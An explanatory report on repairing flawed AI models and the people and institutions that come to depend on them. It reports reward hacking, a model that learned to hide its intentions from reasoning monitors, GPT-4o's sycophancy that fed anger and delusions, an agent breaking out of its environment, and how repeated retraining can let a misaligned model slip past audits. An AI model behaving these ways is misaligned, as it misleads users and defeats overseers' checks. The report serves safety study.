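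The researchers also tried teaching the model the same idea in advance, by training it on made-up documents in which reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to absorb the idea. It expressed this belief when asked directly, under adversarial prompting and in debate, and it described its own hacking more favourably. Yet the documents did not inoculate the model. A developer who checked this repair by asking the model what it believed would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

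*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the related concern that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. So a developer should test a repaired model in settings that resemble the training tasks where the hacking began, as well as in ordinary conversation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out goblins because it knew which words to look for. But in subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect in 2025, and other researchers have since repeated their experiment many times.

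*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats. They ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and remove any answers that refer to cats. They then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A student that has picked up the trait names cats more often than the original model would, even though it was trained only on numbers.

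*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. This is probably because the two start with the same weights, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights in the same direction that learning the teacher's trait would. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer builds several versions on one pretrained model, and it should be smaller when the successor has its own pretraining.

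Deleting an old model's text from the training data may not be enough to keep its flaws out of a new model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, and a flawed judge model scored them. The student still picked up the judge's preference through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model. A developer that uses last year's model to grade this year's could reduce the risk by choosing a judge from another model family.

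A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour could strengthen the student's preference for another, sometimes by more than it strengthened the preference for the original colour. A developer that checks a successor only for the known flaw could miss the altered trait.

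It is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* is right, developers that update all of a model's weights have less to worry about. The early results with GPT-4o can't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A preference for cats is also much simpler than a habit of probing networks, so these experiments don't show how often a serious flaw would spread this way.

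### Early and late intervention

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that flaws in what a model knows become harder to remove as training goes on, which is a reason for developers to intervene as early as possible. The evidence is much weaker for flaws in how a model tends to behave.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how filtering training data affects a model's knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that contained those terms. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing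 needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. One such safeguard that they tested for comparison, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, failed quickly even when they trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

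The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the question, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Where filtering does work, it has to be done before pretraining, so a developer that realises later that it should have left out a topic must start pretraining again or accept a weaker safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the result extends to general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. A model can pick up a tendency without any particular document, whereas precise facts come from a small number of documents. They also attacked models that another team had trained on data with harmful content filtered out, and these did not consistently resist better than models trained on unfiltered data.

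In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on data that differed only in how it portrayed AI. They then had each model choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, in thousands of invented situations. For two of the models, they had added documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1 percent of the training data.

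| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices in situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9 percent of the time in situations like those in the documents, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Choosing between two written options is easier than acting well in a long task, so these percentages don't measure how often the models would misbehave in use.

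Two other results in the study weaken the case for acting early. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so the early exposure did no lasting harm here. Adding good documents only in the last 10 percent of base training gave most of the benefit. A full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, so a developer that kept a checkpoint from the 90 percent mark could add them with roughly a tenth of that computing.

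Adding safety data from the very start of pretraining isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) compared smaller models trained on 600 billion tokens. The models began seeing harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests, at the start, after 20 percent or after 60 percent of training. Until then, the later starters saw only safe data. When the models generated text ordinarily, those that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest. After further training on maths problems, the 20 percent start held up best. When the models used a method that checks for signs of harmful content as they write, starting immediately was usually best. Earlier starters saw more safety data, but more of it didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

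*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that late training can reverse early training. The researchers had models choose which ship to send on a trade route. One model first read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. In later cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

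They then repeated the last stage with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour profit over the charter. After this, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The same change in reverse cut the other model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent.

If 164 examples can reverse a tendency, repairing a flaw late may take very little training, but a few careless examples in the next round could undo the repair. The 164 examples also showed the exact choice at issue, so a developer has to understand a flaw quite well before writing examples like them. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples, their largest model followed those two only 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never been trained on text about the charter.

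The reversal was also hard to see in conversation, because the model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. As with the made-up documents in *Shallow Beliefs*, a developer can find out whether a repair has worked only by testing what the model does.

None of these experiments followed a real flaw from discovery to repair. Together, they suggest that repairing a tendency late can take little work, but the repair may not last. They also suggest that leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start lasts longer, but that achieving the same result afterwards takes a great deal of work.

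### Copies that nobody can recall

How long a repair needs to last depends partly on who holds the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can retire the flawed version and repeat the repair if it wears off. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version and remove the old one from its website. But the International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says there is no way to implement a "wholesale rollback" of copies people have already downloaded.

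People will also have fine-tuned some of those copies and shared the results, and each of those models may have the original flaw. The developer may not know these models exist. People who switch to the corrected version and fine-tune it can undo a shallow repair, sometimes by accident, because training on harmless data can weaken safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it closely and perhaps find its flaws sooner, but it also makes containment nearly impossible. A developer that plans to publish therefore has more reason to search for flaws first and to build in its most important safeguards during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues point out that suitable training data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost might deter a casual attacker, but probably not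 a well-funded one.

### Rewinding and retraining

A developer that still controls its model can return to a checkpoint from before the flaw and train again. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, bases a general strategy on this in *Putting up Bumpers*. The strategy is meant for AI systems about as capable as human experts, and it assumes that developers won't understand alignment well enough to get it right on the first attempt.

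The developer audits the model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel, such as studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. When an audit finds a warning sign, staff look for the approximate cause by reading training logs, testing a series of checkpoints or running small experiments. They then rewind as far as necessary, change the training and try again. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, or until repeated failures show that they need another plan. Staff keep monitoring the model after release and may restart the process if they find a problem.

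Bowman gives an early example. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks, and Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning in response. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The example shows that a developer can catch a flaw and act on it before release, but not that testing and adjusting the training reliably produces a sound model.

Frequent audits limit how much training each rewind throws away. Let A be the cost of an audit, c the cost of a day's training, f the number of flaws that appear per day, and T the number of days between audits. If flaws begin at random times and every audit catches them, a flaw runs for T/2 days on average before someone finds it. Then

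cost per day = A/T + f × c × T/2

The combined daily cost of audits and discarded training is lowest when T = √(2A/(f × c)), where T is the number of days between audits, A is the cost of an audit, f is the average number of new flaws per day and c is the daily cost of training. If an audit costs $20,000, training costs $100,000 a day and a flaw appears every 40 days, the best interval is 4 days and the combined cost is $10,000 a day. Auditing every 16 days would save on audits but raise the total to more than $21,000 a day. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of finding what caused each flaw. If each audit catches only half of the flaws present, the average flaw goes undetected for three times as long.

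The main objection to the strategy, which Bowman raises himself, is that retrying selects for models that pass the tests, and such models may not be sound. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent, varied tests could plausibly retry thousands of times without weakening the tests much, but that with only two or three such tests, even a handful of attempts could let a misaligned model through.

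If the same flaw survives every retry and each test independently misses it 30 percent of the time, a flawed model passes two tests 9 percent of the time. The chance that at least one flawed model has passed is then 38 percent after five attempts and 85 percent after 20. With six tests, the chance is only about 1.4 percent after 20 attempts but 52 percent after 1,000, so Bowman's larger figure requires much better tests. If each of the six tests missed the flaw only 10 percent of the time, the chance after 1,000 attempts would be about 0.1 percent.

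The tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Several may rely on the model's written reasoning, for example, and would fail together if that reasoning became misleading. The developer's adjustments can also make a test less reliable, as when OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning and the model learned to hide its intentions. Bowman therefore wants developers to fix the cause of a warning sign rather than just hide the sign. It would also help to reserve at least one test for use only on models that the developer believes are ready for release.

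A developer should also be more suspicious of a model that passes after a long run of failures. Suppose the tests pass every sound model and 5 percent of flawed ones. If half of all attempts produce a flawed model, about 5 percent of the models that pass will be flawed, but if 95 percent of attempts do, about half of those that pass will be flawed. After 20 failures in a row, the second case is much more likely than the first.

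Bowman proposes checking the tests by having researchers who know all of them build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. If the model passes, the tests need work, but catching it is weaker evidence that the tests work, because a model can be misaligned in many ways that the researchers didn't try. He also expects the approach to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

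Rewinding can also mean discarding a large part of a training run because of a single warning, and not every flaw justifies that. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it would set severity thresholds for three responses: containing the problem immediately, correcting it during training, and correcting it before the next run. An agent that breaks out of its environment needs an immediate response, but goblins could reasonably wait for the next run, provided someone makes sure that run hasn't already started.

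Rewinding a flawed model corrects only that model. Other models may have trained on its text or its judgments, and they keep whatever they learned. OpenAI now plans to evaluate internal models that serve as teachers for others, even those it never releases, and to filter synthetic training data more strictly. To find every affected model, a developer needs to record which model supplied each training run's starting weights, which models wrote the training text and which scored the answers.

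## How people and institutions come to depend on flawed behaviour

After a developer repairs every affected model, it still has to deal with the people who use them. Users may be attached to the way the old model talked. Companies may have written software around its quirks, researchers may have published results based on a faulty test, and officials may have made thousands of decisions that someone must reopen one by one. These are the switching costs in the cost model, and the developer usually bears only a small part of them.

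People can come to depend on a flaw even if they dislike it. Suppose a model always puts a polite sentence before the data a customer asks for, so the customer writes a program that deletes the first line of every answer. When the developer fixes this, the program starts deleting the first line of data, perhaps without raising an error. Prompts, the written instructions that customers give a model, can cause the same problem. A customer who finds a model too wordy may tell it to be extremely brief, and after the developer corrects the wordiness, the same prompt may make the model leave out important information.

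Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, says that once a system has enough users, someone will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. If one customer in 1,000 relies on a particular quirk, a developer with 100 customers has about a 10 percent chance of breaking something for at least one of them by removing it. A developer with 10,000 customers should expect to break something for about ten. The disruption from a change therefore depends on how widely people use a system as well as how long they have used it.

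### Two corrections of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. In 2025 it withdrew an update to the model, and later the model itself, with very different results.

The update rolled out to all users over 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the problem, including some of the model supporting delusions.

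By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night, staff reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

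Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while, and some expert testers said that the updated model "felt" slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

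The users' approval was poor evidence because people often like being agreed with, and it may also have helped cause the flaw. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that the new reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

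OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected strongly, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Subscribers also told OpenAI that they needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas.

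On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had already released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, and it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. The retirement did not affect access through the API, which lets other software call the model.

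| | April 2025 update | August 2025 removal | 2026 retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long people had used it | Up to five days | About 15 months | About 21 months |
| What users got instead | The previous version of the same model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with an adjustable tone |
| Notice | None | Too little for some subscribers | 15 days, and longer for some organisations |
| Outcome | The update stayed withdrawn | OpenAI restored the model for subscribers | The retirement went ahead |

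The first two cases fit the idea that dependence grows with time, but time was not the only difference. In April, OpenAI was repairing a recognised flaw in an update that users were complaining about, and the rollback restored a familiar version. In August, it was replacing an older product that the protesters wanted to keep, and the replacement had a different manner. The 2026 retirement is evidence against a simple link between time and difficulty, because it went ahead even though people had used GPT-4o for six months longer. Notice and a closer substitute probably helped.

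The 0.1 percent figure is also a weaker measure than it seems of how many people still depended on the model. OpenAI gave no absolute number, but 0.1 percent of the 500 million users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. If the percentage is of all users, it includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among subscribers must have been higher. A small share can also include the people who would find the change hardest, and with a people-pleasing model, they may be the people the flaw affects most.

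### Two faulty coding benchmarks

Researchers depend on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. One of these is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It contains 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in an open-source Python program, and a model passes a task if its fix passes hidden tests. Many tasks in an earlier version were faulty, so OpenAI had 1,699 of that version's tasks each checked by three experts and kept only those that seemed sound.

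The SWE-bench Verified benchmark became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Other organisations built their own systems to run the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on 484 of the tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

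About 18 months after SWE-bench Verified was published, OpenAI audited 138 of its tasks that the o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit identified serious problems in 59.4 percent of them, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Some tests checked for details that the task never mentioned. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

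The percentage applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI chose to audit. It represents about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, though the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit may also have faults. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

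The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. A rise of that size could therefore reflect little improvement in ability, though this doesn't prove that all of it came from memory.

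OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent), and human engineers found 249 (34.1 percent).

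| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI recommended it from February to July 2026 |
| What OpenAI checked | 138 difficult tasks out of 500 | All 731 public tasks by automated filter, then 286 in depth |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4 percent of those audited; at least 16 percent of the benchmark | About 30 percent of the public tasks |
| What people had built on it | Model announcements, tracking of dangerous capabilities, outside test systems | Model announcements, outside test systems and a public dashboard |

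The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70 percent from those tasks, so at least 10 points of the best score came from broken ones. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, because some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and a model may meet an unstated requirement by luck or from memory.

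Others had already built on the newer benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a test system, a copy of the dataset for others to use and a dashboard of results. CAIS checked its system by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Such a check can confirm that two organisations run a benchmark in the same way, but both could be using the same faulty tasks.

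OpenAI took 18 months to find the first benchmark's faults and about five months to reject its replacement. There was probably less to undo the second time, but OpenAI had also just learned what to look for, and it says newer models make this kind of checking much easier. A shorter delay can therefore come from better tools as well as more care.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the second correction. In its February announcement, it said it had checked SWE-bench Pro for leaked answers and found fewer than in the old benchmark. It didn't report auditing the tests, although it had just found faulty tests in the old benchmark too. Anyone who replaces a flawed measure should check the new one for every flaw that led them to give up the old one.

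If researchers kept the result of each task as well as the total, they can repair part of the damage in minutes by removing the broken tasks and recalculating old scores. Leaked answers are harder to correct for, because researchers would need to know which tasks each model had seen.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An official decision is harder to undo than a benchmark score, which people can stop quoting. The decision can take away someone's income, and reversing it later doesn't undo what happened in between. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often treating them as fraudsters.

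From 2013, the authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using it was discriminatory. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of why a score was high. They therefore had little chance of noticing that the model was unfair.

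Officials used the model to help choose whom to check, but it didn't set the amount a family had to repay. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and wrongly labelled some parents' debts as the result of intent or gross negligence.

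A fairer model would have spared some families an investigation, but the harsh repayment rule would still have applied to anyone officials selected in other ways. The official figures don't separate these causes of harm. Parents can qualify for redress if officials treated them with bias, applied the law too harshly or wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and none of these grounds requires establishing whether the model selected them.

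Recognition took years, even though people inside the authority knew of the problem. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged the parents in one of the group investigations and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The National Ombudsman criticised the same investigation that August. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

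One family's case shows how the harm grew in the meantime. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother over eight benefit years, though part of this was justified. It deducted the debt from her other benefits, which left her short of money and led to further debts. From 2017 it also took part of her wages, leaving her with €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. This continued until 2022, more than a year after the government resigned over the scandal.

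She received €197,092 in compensation, and on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held that the State was also liable for the harm to her three children. The ruling doesn't automatically apply to other families, but members of parliament have already asked the government about it (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Nine years after the last benefit year in the case, who can claim is still unsettled.

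### Reopening decisions one by one

About 69,000 people applied for redress. By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to questions from the Dutch lower house. About a third of these victims (14,805) had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a full assessment. The quick check helped get money to some families early, but its rejections were not reliable enough to close a case.

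Redress had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or about €158,000 per recognised victim, and the government had budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent was compensation from the main assessments and the flat payment of €30,000. The rest included debt relief, payments for further damage and the running of the operation. The organisation that handles the cases had 2,320 full-time posts in January 2025.

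The process was still slow despite all this money. Courts had set the organisation 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to assess further losses, such as a home or a job. Clearing that queue would have taken another 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government therefore asked these parents to use two newer routes, which pay fixed amounts for particular kinds of loss and need less investigation.

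By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed for such losses and 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. In September, one of the two routes was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Four in five claimants were choosing this slower route.

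These figures can't show how much of the cost comes from delay. Some families would have needed redress even if the authority had acted on Palmen's memo, and the €30,000 minimum was a political choice. But faster action could have stopped the authority from taking part of the mother's wages for five years, which might have prevented her later debts and part of her three children's claim.

Missing records made the work harder and shaped the rules. When officials designed the redress policy in 2020, they knew the authority had no central record of letters in cases staff had handled by hand, and they assumed its other records were incomplete too. So when a parent who had lost benefits for not answering a letter said it never arrived, officials accepted the parent's account if they could find no copy.

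According to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), staff then questioned the policy several times, and one report mentioned information about sent letters, but each time the organisation kept the policy or made only small changes. In the summer of 2024 it learned that a record of letters sent and replies received had existed all along, unknown to the people responsible for redress, and that the benefits office still used it in its daily work.

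The government decided not to reopen decisions already made in parents' favour. It says only reassessing each family would show how many decisions would have been different. Some parents may also have qualified on other grounds, which officials never examined because one ground was enough. Families had relied on these decisions, and a second round of accusations would have done new harm. In this case, leaving possible errors in place was probably better than correcting them.

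The government had revised the redress scheme's routes for claiming further damage several times to help parents, but this also led some of them to hold back in case a better route appeared. In March 2026 it promised to make no more substantive changes to those routes, though other parts of the scheme continued to change. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes an October bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available from local councils. Revision puts little burden on the people affected only if they can act now and still benefit from later improvements.

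### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A developer can make it easier for customers to switch to a new model by letting them choose when to change. It can offer pinned versions, which are copies of a model that customers can request by name and that stay the same while the developer releases newer ones. Customers can then test the new version beside the old one and fix their software before they switch.

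The developer has to keep chips available for each pinned version, even if few people use it. As an invented example, suppose one running copy of a large model needs eight chips at $3 an hour each, or about $210,000 a year. If a reliable service needs ten copies, each pinned version costs $2.1 million a year. That cost barely falls as customers leave, so the last few customers can be very expensive to serve.

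Pinning a model version also preserves its flaws. Updating the filters around the old model protects users only from problems the filters can detect. Suppose 500,000 people a day kept using an over-agreeable model, and its flattery led to seriously bad advice for one in 10,000 of them each day. That would be 50 cases a day, or about 9,000 over six months. Nobody has published such a rate for GPT-4o, and without one it is hard to say whether restoring the model in August 2025 did more good than harm.

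Retirement dates limit this harm. The right amount of notice depends on how much harm the flaw does each day and how much customers save by having time to prepare. Suppose that switching would cost customers a total of $5 million with no notice, $2 million with 14 days' notice and $1 million with 90 days' notice. The table adds to these costs the harm the old version does during the notice period.

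| Harm per day | Total with no notice | Total with 14 days | Total with 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5.0 million | $2.1 million | $1.9 million |
| $100,000 | $5.0 million | $3.4 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $5.0 million | $16 million | $91 million |

With these invented figures, a mild flaw justifies three months' notice, a moderate one two weeks, and a severe one none. A developer should therefore publish its normal notice period and say which kinds of flaw will make it withdraw a version at once. Customers who rely on the old version can then prepare a substitute for such emergencies.

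It also helps to offer the old version only on request. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations get the newest models automatically and can turn on some older ones for a limited period. Fewer people then stay on an old version out of habit. The developer should check that customers leave before the deadline, because customers who get repeated extensions learn that they don't need to prepare.

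### Staged release with a comparison group

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. If the developer chooses those users at random and compares them with a random group that still has the old version, it can separate the effects of the update from anything else that changed that week. If OpenAI had stopped the April update at 1 percent of its 500 million users, about 5 million people would have received it.

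Let p be the average rate of a behaviour across the two groups, and d the difference between them. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

independent observations. If an update raises the share of over-agreeable answers from 5 to 6 percent, the developer needs about 8,300 answers from each group. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 240,000 sessions from each. In a service with 5 million sessions a day, a 1 percent group would supply the first sample in about four hours and the second in about five days.

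Someone also has to judge the answers. A person who spends two minutes on each would need more than 550 hours to judge the 16,600 answers in the first example. A model can do this for much less money, but the developer must check that it recognises flattery. The other drawbacks are that one group tries a possibly flawed version while everyone else waits for an update that may be good.

Even a comparison can miss a flaw, as it did with OpenAI's April update. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, but it measured whether they liked the update, and this hid the flaw. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with behaviour, even when the trial results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. Volunteers may notice problems that the company's testers miss, but they aren't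 a random group, so their reactions are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

Some effects appear only after weeks of use. Dependence on a model for companionship is probably one of them, and a four-hour trial can't measure it. A developer could keep a small group of users on the old version for several months after a major release, for comparison. Running both versions costs more and delays improvements for that group, so it makes most sense for changes to a model's personality or memory.

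A benefits office can use the same method by checking a random sample of all applications along with those its model scores as high-risk. This shows how common errors are overall and whether the model finds more of them than chance would. Some families with nothing wrong in their applications will be checked, so the office should keep the checks light and continue paying benefits during them.

### Regression tests and registers

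A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Customers can save a few hundred typical requests, run them on each new version, and look for differences before they switch. Developers can do the same with past failures, as OpenAI now does with sycophancy. The tests take time to write, and someone has to update them when the task changes.

Tests can make a flaw harder to remove. If a customer saves the old model's answers and requires the new one to match them, a repaired model will fail wherever the old answers were wrong. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified have a similar problem, because their tests require details specific to one solution. It is safer to test for what the answer needs to achieve, such as giving the correct total, than for its exact wording. When a new version fails, a person should look at a sample of the failures before deciding which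 version is at fault.

A register records who relies on a system and for what. A developer that hosts its own model knows which accounts use each version, but usually not what they use the answers for. It could ask its largest customers to name a contact and describe any use that affects people's health, money or legal rights. When it finds a flaw, it can warn those customers first. Keeping the register takes staff time and reveals confidential business information, and customers may not keep their entries up to date. If the developer has published the weights, it can register only the users who come forward.

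The register should link each official decision to the model version, the score, the rule officials applied and the letters they sent. The office could then find everyone a flawed version selected and separate them from people harmed by a harsh rule. Without such links, staff have to reconstruct each file. In the Dutch redress operation, preparing a parent's file took 91 days on average in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026, mostly because of backlogs. Some files ran to more than 1,000 pages.

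Such a register contains sensitive information, so the office needs to control who can read it, and to delete entries once people can no longer challenge the decisions. It must also make sure complaint handlers know the register exists. The Dutch benefits office had a record of its letters throughout the first four years of redress, but the record was of no use to the staff deciding whether to believe parents.

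## Limiting what a system may do, so that its errors can be undone

A wrong score does more harm at a benefits office that can stop a family's payments than at one that can only ask for receipts. Similarly, when people discover a flaw in an AI agent late, the harm the flaw has done depends largely on the agent's authority, meaning the actions it can take without further approval.

The harm that a flaw does before anyone finds it is roughly

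harm before discovery = a × h × D

Here a is the number of faulty actions per day, h is the average harm from each, and D is the discovery delay in days. The product of a and h is L, the harm per day in the earlier sum. Better monitoring reduces D. Limits on what the system may do reduce a or h, and a developer can set them before knowing what the flaw is.

### When finding a flaw sooner helps

Suppose an agent approves 1,000 refunds a day for a shop. One in 100 is wrong, and each wrong refund loses $50, so the flaw costs $500 a day. If the shop notices after 40 days, it has lost $20,000. Noticing after 20 days would halve the loss to $10,000. Letting the agent approve only half the refunds, while staff handle the rest correctly, would also halve it. Doing both would cut the loss to $5,000.

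Now suppose another agent can delete either of a company's two databases. Each is worth $1 million, has no backup, and has a 1 percent chance per year of being wrongly deleted. The expected annual loss is again $20,000. Taking away the agent's access to one database halves that loss. Noticing the deletion in five minutes instead of ten saves almost nothing, because the data disappeared in the first second.

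An undo window makes speed useful again. If the company can reverse any deletion within W hours, it suffers the full loss only when nobody notices in time. For discovery times that vary randomly around an average of m hours (an exponential distribution), the chance of that is

chance of missing the window = e^(−W/m)

With a 48-hour window and an average of 24 hours, the chance is about 14 percent, and the expected loss falls from $20,000 to about $2,700. Halving the average to 12 hours or doubling the window to 96 hours cuts the chance to about 2 percent and the expected loss to less than $400.

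### Forms of limit

| Limit | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each agent gets only the access its task requires | Someone has to work out in advance what the task requires |
| Expiring credentials | The agent's key stops working after an hour or a day | An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour |
| Spending and rate caps | Software refuses payments or actions beyond a set amount | A single action below the cap may be enough |
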